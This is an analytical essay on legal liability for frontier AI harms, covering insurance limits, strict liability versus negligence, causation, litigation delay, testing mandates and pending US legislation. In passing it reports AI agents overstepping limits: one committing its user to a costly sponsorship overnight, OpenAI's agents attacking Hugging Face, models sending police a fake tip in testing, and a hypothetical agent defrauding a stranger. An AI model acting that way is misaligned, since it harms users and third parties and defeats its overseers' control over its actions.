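Most insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. Many older business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover harm it causes even though their premiums do not account for it. In 2025, the organization that writes standard American policy forms introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI, which took effect for general liability policies in January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions this year, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. One proposed exclusion, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers do not always use the exclusions they file, and AIG says it has no current plans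 to use its own. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked their policies.

A few insurers and start-ups sell policies written for AI. CSIS puts their upper limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Large companies can buy billions of dollars of cover for familiar risks such as fire. But an executive at Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's policy, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover frontier developers.

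| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $50 million | Largest specialized AI policies |
| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks |
| $500 million | Private liability insurance for one nuclear site |
| $1 billion | Property damage above which the ARCH Act applies |
| $10 billion | Worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack |
| $16.3 billion | Total available for one American nuclear accident |
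| Over $90 billion | Damage to the public from Fukushima |

OpenAI's reported insurance would cover less than a third of the smallest property loss that triggers the ARCH Act, about $1 billion. The act's other main threshold, one hundred deaths, amounts to about the same sum at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. Insurance might not cover some of these disasters at all. Trout considers it nearly certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and disruption of critical infrastructure is one of the act's four triggers.

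An insurer whose policy has a $300 million limit loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. It therefore has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the larger disaster, so the judgment-proof problem applies to the insurer as well as the developer.

Developers know that their insurance is limited. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurance had also not fully covered the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked into captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

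If Congress required $20 billion of cover tomorrow, developers probably could not buy it. The law would either stop frontier development or push developers into captives, which are insurers they own themselves, and no outside insurer would get a chance to inspect a model. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for businesses that use AI agents by 2030, but only if insurers share data, agree on standards and learn to test the systems. Trout and colleagues do not expect ordinary insurers to supply most of the cover for catastrophes.

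### The government as insurer of last resort

Investors could supply some of the missing money by buying catastrophe bonds. These pay a high return, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds are expensive and provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market. Someone would still have to estimate the risk before investors would buy them.

Only the government could cover the largest disasters. After a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid, it would have to help whether or not it had promised to. Trout and colleagues propose that it commit to this in advance. Developers and their insurers would pay for losses up to a limit, as in the nuclear industry, and the government would pay for the rest. In exchange, it could charge premiums and set security requirements. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps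 with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private tester could produce.

The effects of government backing for insurers depend on its terms. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers paid $32.5 billion and then cut back or dropped terrorism cover. Some construction projects stopped because lenders required such cover. Congress then created a federal backstop, which Trout and colleagues describe as a straight subsidy, citing evidence that it encouraged moral hazard. The federal nuclear insurance program, by contrast, has earned the government a modest net income.

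CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI but introduce it in stages. It warns against copying the nuclear system too closely, because that system covers only about a hundred reactors, in known places and under a single regulator. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance like that for nuclear plants, partly because insurers would investigate developers before covering them. A government that covered the largest losses would have the same reason to investigate, and could require capability tests as a condition of coverage.

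## Proof, causation and delay in court

Even under strict liability, a victim must prove that the developer's model caused the harm. That usually means convincing a jury that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the model. The connection between the model and the harm must also be close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible.

### When a model helps a criminal

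A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI wants a federal court to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Strict liability that extended to misuse would defeat both arguments. The plaintiff would still have to show that the gunman would not have attacked without ChatGPT.

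The "more likely than not" standard can let a developer escape liability for a large share of the harm it causes. Suppose groups trying to hack a water utility succeed 6% of the time on their own and 10% of the time with a model's help. Of every ten successful attacks with the model, six would have succeeded without it. The victims of any one attack can show only a 40% chance that it succeeded because of the model, so they all lose. If the groups succeeded 4% of the time without the model, that chance would be 60%, and all the victims would win full damages. The developer therefore pays nothing until its model more than doubles the attackers' chance of success, and then pays even for attacks that would have succeeded anyway. A court could instead award 40% of the damages in the first case, but American courts rarely divide damages this way outside medical cases.

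To determine whether a model increases what people can do, a court needs to compare people working with and without it. Some dangerous capability tests make that comparison.

### Several models, or an altered copy

An attacker might use one company's model to find a software flaw and another's to write the malware. If the attack needed both models, both caused it. But if either model could have done both tasks, each developer can argue that the attack would have happened without its model. Courts often reject that argument when two causes were each sufficient, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. The argument is harder to rebut when the attacker used only one model and could easily have switched to another.

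Victims may not know whose model the attacker used. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could not identify which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. That made sense because the companies sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ in abilities and safeguards, so dividing damages by market share could make a careful developer pay for harm done with a careless developer's model.

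Companies build on each other's models. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a Southeast Asian firm that uses an open American model to build a medical chatbot, which then gives harmful advice. The local firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled, and the victims may not know which country's courts and laws apply. Tran describes European reforms that shift part of the burden of proof to companies, for example by presuming a system was defective unless the company shows otherwise. The EU proposed a separate AI liability directive but never adopted it.

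If the attacker ran an altered copy of a published model, the victims must show that the copy came from the defendant's model. They may also have to show that the dangerous ability came from the original model rather than from later retraining. Ramakrishnan doubts that a developer should necessarily pay if it installed safeguards and somebody else removed them, because such liability could make publishing weights unaffordable. The ARCH Act would still make the developer pay for foreseeable catastrophes if the victims could trace the copy.

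If thieves stole a model's weights, the developer could be liable for negligence. Products liability would not apply, because the developer had not sold or distributed the model. After the 2001 anthrax letters killed a Florida man, the state's Supreme Court recognized that laboratories have a duty to guard dangerous germs against theft and misuse.

### When an agent acts unprompted

AI agents may leave better evidence because the systems that run them often record each step. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A court could read the log to find where the agent exceeded its instructions.

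Yao would use such logs to divide responsibility between users and developers. If an agent drifted from its task without being told to, Yao would compare it to an employee on personal business, for whose acts an employer ordinarily isn't liable. Yao would also apply strict products liability. Together, these rules would tend to protect the user and leave the developer to pay.

California law no longer lets a developer defend itself by arguing that its system acted autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, which in a negligence claim includes showing that the harm was foreseeable. Because nobody can predict the exact path an agent will take, some scholars would ask only whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test could establish a duty of care but thinks it would not settle how to divide the blame.

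### Whether current law covers rogue agents

In October 2026, legal experts warned that the federal government might be unable to hold anyone accountable for harm by AI agents under existing cybersecurity and products liability law, according to Eastland. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, even when the victims are obvious. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm.

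The White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. Stanciuc reported that this warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. The warning did not give victims a new right to sue.

People can generally sue for negligence when carelessness injures them or damages their property, but usually not when it only costs them money, unless they had a special relationship with the defendant. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender that relied on a carelessly prepared audit could not recover its losses from the accountants for negligence. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI agent that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. Even if the developer was careless, the stranger might have no negligence claim against it.

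The same problem arises if an agent repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything. The company may spend heavily investigating the intrusion, but Ramakrishnan thinks it cannot recover those costs under current tort law. That could have been an obstacle if Hugging Face had sued OpenAI. Products liability probably would not have helped either, since OpenAI was testing the agents internally and had not sold them to anyone.

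Replacing negligence with strict liability would not close these gaps by itself. The traditional rule on abnormally dangerous activities covers only physical harm, so the defrauded stranger would still have no claim under it. A statute would also have to cover financial losses, as the AI LEAD Act would.

Ramakrishnan would have courts extend negligence instead. Developers would owe a duty to take care not to release models whose actions would be serious intentional wrongs if a human took them. He relies partly on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who defrauded them. The bank allegedly knew, or should have known, that the employee was likely to commit fraud. A developer arguably has a closer connection to its AI agent's fraud than the bank had to its employee's,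 because the developer made the agent.

### How courts relax proof of causation

If a developer skipped a safety test, a negligence plaintiff must prove both that the model caused the injury and that running the test would have prevented it, perhaps because the developer would have added a safeguard or cancelled the release. A strict liability plaintiff does not have to prove that the test would have prevented the injury. Weil argues that the opacity of AI models makes this very hard to prove, which is one of his reasons for preferring strict liability.

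Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman became fatally ill after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that an overdose is negligent because it makes certain injuries more likely, so when such an injury followed, the trial court could infer that the overdose had caused it.

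Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability could make causation harder to prove. Judges are often lenient about causation when they have seen strong evidence that the defendant was careless, but under strict liability that evidence is officially irrelevant to whether the defendant must pay. Judges might consider it anyway without saying so, or they might dismiss more cases for weak proof of causation. He acknowledges that the second possibility is speculative.

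In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over the suicide of teenager Adam Raine, OpenAI alleged in its answer that he had a mental illness before he used ChatGPT. His family will probably have to persuade a jury that he would otherwise have lived, and the chat logs alone may not be enough to prove it. The family's allegation that OpenAI rushed its testing could make a court more lenient about this proof and more willing to let the jury decide.

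### Letting a jury infer carelessness

Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" to make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaved in a plainly unacceptable way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer that its developer had been careless. The plaintiff would not need an expert to identify the missing precaution. The doctrine resembles the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens only when somebody was careless.

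He suggests two ways to define a malfunction:

- The model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it.
- The model violated a clear expectation of safety held by its user or by other people.

In the milder version of the doctrine, the jury may infer carelessness but does not have to. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care. Either version would help plaintiffs who cannot find a willing expert. Ramakrishnan observes that many independent evaluators used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

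The doctrine would remove much of strict liability's advantage in cases like these. Suppose victims have a 40% chance of proving causation, and those who succeed have a 50% chance of then proving carelessness. The table shows their chance of winning under different rules.

| Rule | Chance of proving causation | Chance of establishing carelessness | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 40% | 50% | 20% |
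| Negligence with the malfunction doctrine | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Strict liability | 40% | Not required | 40% |
| Strict liability, if judges demand more proof of causation | 32% | Not required | 32% |

With these figures, the doctrine closes 60% of the gap between negligence and strict liability. If strict liability made judges slightly stricter about causation, the rest of the gap would disappear.

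The doctrine would help victims less in cases of misuse. A model that helps a thief write ordinary computer code has not malfunctioned, because it is meant to write code. A developer could also avoid liability by persuading the jury that it took every reasonable precaution, so victims would still bear the risk that remained. The developer would have a reason to test and keep records, as it does under ordinary negligence, because they could help its defense.

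### How long the cases take

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) describes the settlement as mediated. The company announced its bankruptcy nine months after agreeing to settle.

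Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. Their claims include negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 a judge grouped their case with a dozen others, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The cases then had to wait for a trial judge. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July, that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. In August the judge appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs.

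More suits followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that four new private cases would probably join the Raine proceeding. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI separately. Counting an earlier suit by Florida, nine state courts had many of the same claims before them and could reach different answers.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how long a very large case can take. BP's oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in April 2010, killing 11 workers. A judge found BP grossly negligent in September 2014. In 2016 a court approved a settlement of about $20 billion with the federal government and five states, with payments running into the 2030s.

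Many victims of BP's 2010 oil spill did not have to wait long for compensation. A fund paid for by BP began paying claims that August and had paid out about $6 billion by early 2012. Federal law made BP strictly liable for the spill, and nobody doubted whose well the oil came from. BP was also rich and under heavy political pressure to pay. Strict liability could speed up payment after an AI disaster if it was obvious which model was responsible. If it was not obvious, the developer would have good reason to contest the claims.

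AI will change a great deal during a long case. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The ruling against BP came more than four years after the blowout. At METR's estimated pace, that is enough time for 14 doublings, though nobody knows whether the pace will last.

This delay is a particular problem for negligence, because developers learn what courts expect partly from earlier rulings. A ruling on the precautions for GPT-4o, the 2024 model at issue in the Raine case, may offer little guidance for a much more capable agent. Under strict liability, a developer only needs to know that it will pay for the harm, not which precautions a court would require.

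### What delay does to deterrence

A slow court can still deter a developer that expects to lose, but delay weakens the deterrent because the developer can invest the money until it has to pay. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1 billion payable in eight years is worth about $467 million now. If the developer also thinks the victims have only a 40% chance of proving causation, its expected cost falls to about $187 million.

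Cutting the delay to four years would raise that cost to $273 million, while doubling the victims' chance of proving causation would raise it to $373 million. Legislators could also offset the delay by adding interest to awards. Simple interest of 7% a year would turn the $1 billion award into $1.56 billion after eight years, worth $728 million today before allowing for the chance that the victims lose.

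Investors react to a disaster before a court rules. BP's shares lost about half their value within roughly ten weeks of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, years before the judge ruled. Executives who still worked at an AI developer and had kept their shares would feel a similar loss immediately.

A developer's executives may leave before an accident happens. Suppose a model has a 5% chance each year of causing a disaster, and only its developer knows. The chance of a disaster over eight years is about 34%, but an executive who sells their shares and leaves after three years has only a 14% chance of still being there when it happens. The share price won't reflect the danger when they sell, because investors don't know about it. For such an executive, the wait between release and accident weakens deterrence more than the wait between accident and verdict.

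A company close to failure may gamble to survive, and Ramakrishnan points out that a pending case can lead a company to do the same. If a developer has $5 billion and an 80% chance of losing it all in the case, a second disaster would add only $1 billion to its expected losses, because the first case already accounts for $4 billion. Any public danger from racing ahead would therefore be greatest while the first case was still in court.

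Weil proposes announcing the liability rule in advance, so that developers can take it into account before anything goes wrong. Advance notice could matter more than faster trials. If a developer sees a 30% chance that courts will adopt strict liability, and expects to owe nothing otherwise, a $1 billion award in eight years has an expected cost of $140 million today. An instant verdict would raise that to $300 million, while a statute that removed the doubt would raise it to $467 million even with the eight-year wait. These figures assume that victims can prove causation, which a statute could make easier by requiring developers to keep logs.

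## Liability in place of testing rules, or alongside them

American law usually subjects dangerous industries to both regulation and lawsuits. A drug company must run the tests that the Food and Drug Administration requires before it can sell a new drug, and patients can still sue if the drug hurts them. Companies that produce toxic waste must follow federal rules for disposing of it, and they are liable for the harm it does. Anyone who wants strict liability to replace testing rules for AI has to explain why AI should be different.

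### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, which favors liability. A poorly informed regulator will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. But the government knows more about some dangers, such as whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work. Developers also know more about a danger only if they have looked for it, and liability can discourage them from looking.

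Liability also relies on each developer's own estimate of the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release models may be those that judge them safest, even if that judgment is irrational. Suppose five developers could each earn $200 million from similar models, and each release would cause $300 million in expected damages. The developers estimate those damages at $150 million, $250 million, $300 million, $350 million and $450 million. The average estimate is correct, but the developer with the lowest estimate still releases its model. Weil would address overconfidence by making insurance compulsory, because insurers tend to be more cautious. But insurers can also be too optimistic, and a developer would buy from the one that quoted the lowest price.

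Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation to liability for the largest disasters. Alphabet could probably pay for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, but no developer could pay for damage on the scale of COVID-19.

A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. A company can often trace a break-in by an AI agent, but investigators might never learn which model helped someone make a pathogen. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that election interference rarely gives anyone a claim for damages.

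Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts spend nothing on a risk until someone sues, while a regulator needs staff every year. But a frontier AI regulator would have only a handful of companies to watch. A House draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, up from $15 million now, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. By comparison, large American technology companies are spending more than $700 billion on AI this year, by a Bloomberg count that Ramakrishnan cites. Delayed releases would probably be a bigger drawback of a testing rule than the regulator's budget.

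Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. The worst AI risks look similar, because the developer might be unable to pay for the harm or might never be sued. The best argument for liability is that developers know more than regulators, but this mainly supports letting developers choose their safeguards and is a weaker reason to let them decide whether to look for danger at all.

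### A minimum standard plus liability

Shavell also built a model in which safety regulation and liability work better together than either does alone. As Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) explain in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, the regulator in this model must set one standard for all companies because it does not know how much harm each could do. Liability adjusts to the harm, but it is too weak because some companies escape suit or cannot pay.

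Suppose three developers could cause disasters costing $2 billion, $20 billion and $200 billion. Each can take no precautions, which leaves a 2% chance of disaster, or choose the basic, advanced or comprehensive regime from Ramakrishnan's example. Those regimes cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million, and lower the chance to 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. All three developers are strictly liable and can pay for the harm, but victims have a 30% chance of proving their case.

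| Policy | $2 billion developer | $20 billion developer | $200 billion developer | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best regime for each | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | $580 million |
| Strict liability alone | None | Basic | Comprehensive | $650 million |
| Best single standard alone | Comprehensive | Comprehensive | Comprehensive | $822 million |
| Strict liability with an advanced minimum | Advanced | Advanced | Comprehensive | $610 million |

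The minimum standard makes the two smaller developers more careful, and liability makes the third go beyond the minimum. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without liability.

The result changes if each developer has only $5 billion. Liability then no longer gives the most dangerous developer enough reason to go beyond the minimum, and the regulator should require the comprehensive regime from everyone. A testing rule therefore needs to be stricter for disasters that developers could not pay for.

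### When a company cannot predict the court

Liability can also fail when every victim sues and every company can pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, the published version of the 1987 paper, study a company that faces a negligence rule but does not know how much care a court will demand. Its expected cost is

C(x) + A(x)R(x)

where x is its level of care, C(x) is the cost of that care, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the chance that a court finds the care inadequate.

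Taking more care makes an accident less likely and improves a company's chance of winning in court if one happens. When the company is almost sure how much care the court will demand, a little extra care greatly improves that chance, so the company may take more care than is efficient. When it is very unsure, extra care hardly changes its chance of winning, so it may take too little. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and frontier AI is in much the same position today.

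Suppose victims of the developer that could cause a $20 billion disaster can always prove causation. The advanced regime is best for society. The developer sees a 50% chance that a court would require no precautions, a 20% chance that it would require the basic regime, and a 30% chance that it would require the comprehensive one. The basic regime would cost the developer $10 million plus 30% of $200 million in expected harm, or $70 million. The advanced regime would cost it $50 million plus 30% of $100 million, or $80 million, so it chooses the basic regime.

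Now suppose a new law requires the basic regime, which the developer already uses. No court will then accept less, so the developer raises its estimates of the other two outcomes in proportion, to 40% and 60%. Its expected cost is now $130 million with the basic regime and $110 million with the advanced one, so it switches to the advanced regime, although the law requires only the basic one. This is why Kolstad and colleagues recommend setting the legal minimum below the level of care that is best for society.

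The example depends on how the developer interprets the new law. If it expected lenient courts to adopt the legal minimum as their standard, it would stay with the basic regime. A legal minimum also makes matters worse if uncertainty was already making companies too careful. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needed one more assumption, though a mild one.

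The argument applies only to negligence, since a strictly liable developer does not have to guess what a court will consider careful. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also applies only to negligence. It finds that combining liability with regulation may be best when damages cannot fully compensate victims, as when they die. Both papers support adding testing rules to existing liability law. The case for adding them to the ARCH Act has to rest on Shavell's points about developers that escape suit or cannot pay, and on developers' incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities.

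### Why Weil puts liability first

Weil's main argument is that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable models safe, so a regulator cannot write that knowledge into a rule. By contrast, engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so a regulator can require it. He thinks no rules for AI could ensure safety, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of ability. Rules are good at spreading established precautions, but strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new ones.

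Weil expects developers to adopt the most worthwhile precautions without being required to, if they have to pay for the harm they cause. For further precautions, a regulator has to estimate the risk and the cost of each rule, and will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Weil therefore thinks regulation would hold back more innovation than liability would for the same reduction in risk.

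This is a strong argument against detailed rules on how to build a model. It is less convincing against a duty to test, which can leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. The claim that developers would adopt good precautions anyway also depends on their being able to pay damages and expecting victims to win in court. In the table above, two of the three developers take too few precautions under strict liability alone.

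*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) grants that liability is a poor way to pay for safety research. Everyone can use a research result at the same time, and the company that paid for it can rarely keep it secret for long. Better tests have the same problem. Suppose a new test would cost $60 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million in expected damages. Together they would save $100 million, but none would pay for it alone. Weil recommends funding safety research through prizes, other subsidies and philanthropy.

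Weil also grants that liability has little effect on governments. Many are immune from suit, and their officials respond more to politics than to money. Liability would do little if a government took over the leading labs, although he notes that most regulation would have the same weakness. A private lab might also be unable to stop hackers working for a foreign state from stealing its model, however much it would owe afterward. He thinks this risk may justify security rules and direct government help.

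### What changed Ramakrishnan's mind

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote in May 2024 that if they had to choose, they would probably take regulation over tort law. In their view, lawsuits could help fill the gap until regulation arrived, and afterward could punish violations that the regulator missed and give companies a reason to do more than the rules required. They also thought lobbyists would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

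Four months later, Ramakrishnan published a Wall Street Journal opinion piece titled "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI." He argued that detailed rules might be premature because people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In his 2026 article, he quotes that passage and writes that understanding is still poor, but "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging."

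He gives several examples. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In June 2026, it reported that one model had reached that point. Anthropic delayed releasing a model in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Ramakrishnan now thinks it is becoming untenable to rely mainly on lawsuits and penalties after harm occurs. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to let independent firms or officials check that they do it well. He would also keep negligence suits, partly because companies might capture a regulator or know much more than it does. His view has therefore changed less than the 2024 headline suggests. He had already co-written an article that preferred regulation, and he mostly changed his mind about whether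 it was time to regulate.

That doesn't answer Weil's point that regulators may not know what to require. But regulators need to know less to require investigation than to list approved safeguards, especially if independent experts can change the tests as models improve.

Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, also favor direct regulation, starting with reporting rules. They think the cyberattack reporting required by a 2022 federal law could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators had not left data collection to private companies. Early reports on AI would help both regulators and insurers. But a duty to report covers only what a company knows, so it works much better for break-ins than for dangerous abilities that nobody has tested.

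### How a testing rule changes a lawsuit

If a company breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed, courts often treat the violation as strong or conclusive evidence of negligence. So if a developer skipped a mandatory test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, victims would not need to argue that a careful company would have run the test. Under the ARCH Act, victims would not need to show carelessness at all, though the violation might still support punitive damages.

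Following a regulation normally helps a company in a negligence case but does not guarantee that it wins. Legislators could make compliance a complete defense, which developers might request in return for accepting a testing mandate. In the example with the uncertain court, such a defense would let the developer adopt the basic regime for $10 million and owe nothing after a disaster. The chance of disaster would stay at 1%, twice what it would be with the advanced regime.

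Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of compliance defenses because such defenses give companies less reason to do more than the rules require, and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young. They also advise against copying Section 230, the law that broadly protects online platforms from liability for what users post. A compliance defense would do less damage if regulators kept the required tests demanding and up to date, but advocates of liability doubt that they can. Under strict liability, a complete defense would also bring back the residual risk problem, since victims of a compliant developer would get nothing.

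The two approaches fit together best in how they handle test records. In an earlier example, a test report raised the victims' chance of winning from 30% to 60%, so the developer saved money by not testing. A mandate requires the test anyway. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, releasing it unfixed would cost the developer $600 million in expected damages. The fix costs $60 million and halves those damages, so the developer applies it. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to fix the danger that the mandated test finds, and the regulator does not have to decide which fix to require.

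The developer would still have a reason to run the mandatory test badly, because a weak report gives victims less evidence. That makes independent testers more important under strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, and treat doing so as evidence of care. Under strict liability, evidence of care would not help a developer avoid paying compensation.

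### California's move from liability to disclosure

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that did not. A year later he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called SB 1047 "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 more focused on transparency.

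Schwarcz and Wolff approve of the change, but SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is too small to make a developer run an expensive test. If a developer had promised a $5 million test in its safety framework, skipping the test and paying one maximum penalty would save $4 million. Bad publicity or the risk of a lawsuit would have to outweigh that saving. SB 53 therefore still depends on ordinary tort law to deter the harms it describes.

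California has not tried the trade that the ARCH Act would make, because SB 1047 was not a strict liability bill. The state gave up a new duty of care in exchange for disclosure requirements and left existing negligence law in place.

### The debate in Washington

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make the creators of AI "liable for what they build and generate," as Stanciuc reported. Bessent was defending existing law, which is mostly based on negligence, though his words could also describe strict liability.

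Senators from both parties were negotiating a different approach that month. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

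A duty of care comes from tort law, but here the government would enforce it before anyone was hurt. The power to block a release would also apply to a developer that could not pay for a disaster. To use that power well, the government would need test results.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators disagreed over who should run those tests and had published no text by mid-September. Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons.

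The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons. Without the draft's text, nobody could tell whether this would apply to a state strict liability law. If it did, developers would avoid the ARCH Act in exchange for federal oversight.

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the Senate bill the most likely route to action in 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

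The Great American AI Act combines the two approaches more explicitly. Large developers would have to hire federally licensed organizations to assess whether the developers were controlling catastrophic risks, and would also face outside audits. For three years, the draft would block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. It would preserve existing common law claims, including those for defective products, and state laws on what happens after a company deploys a model.

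A state that passed the ARCH Act could therefore probably still apply it to harm from a released model. A developer might argue that the federal law blocked the rest of the act, including liability for an agent that escaped during internal testing. That argument would be harder to make if the state's judges had adopted strict liability on their own, because the draft protects common-law remedies.

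Some Democrats are pursuing both approaches through separate bills. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Cantwell announced a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day in October that Trahan released the CLAIM Act, her draft strict liability bill.
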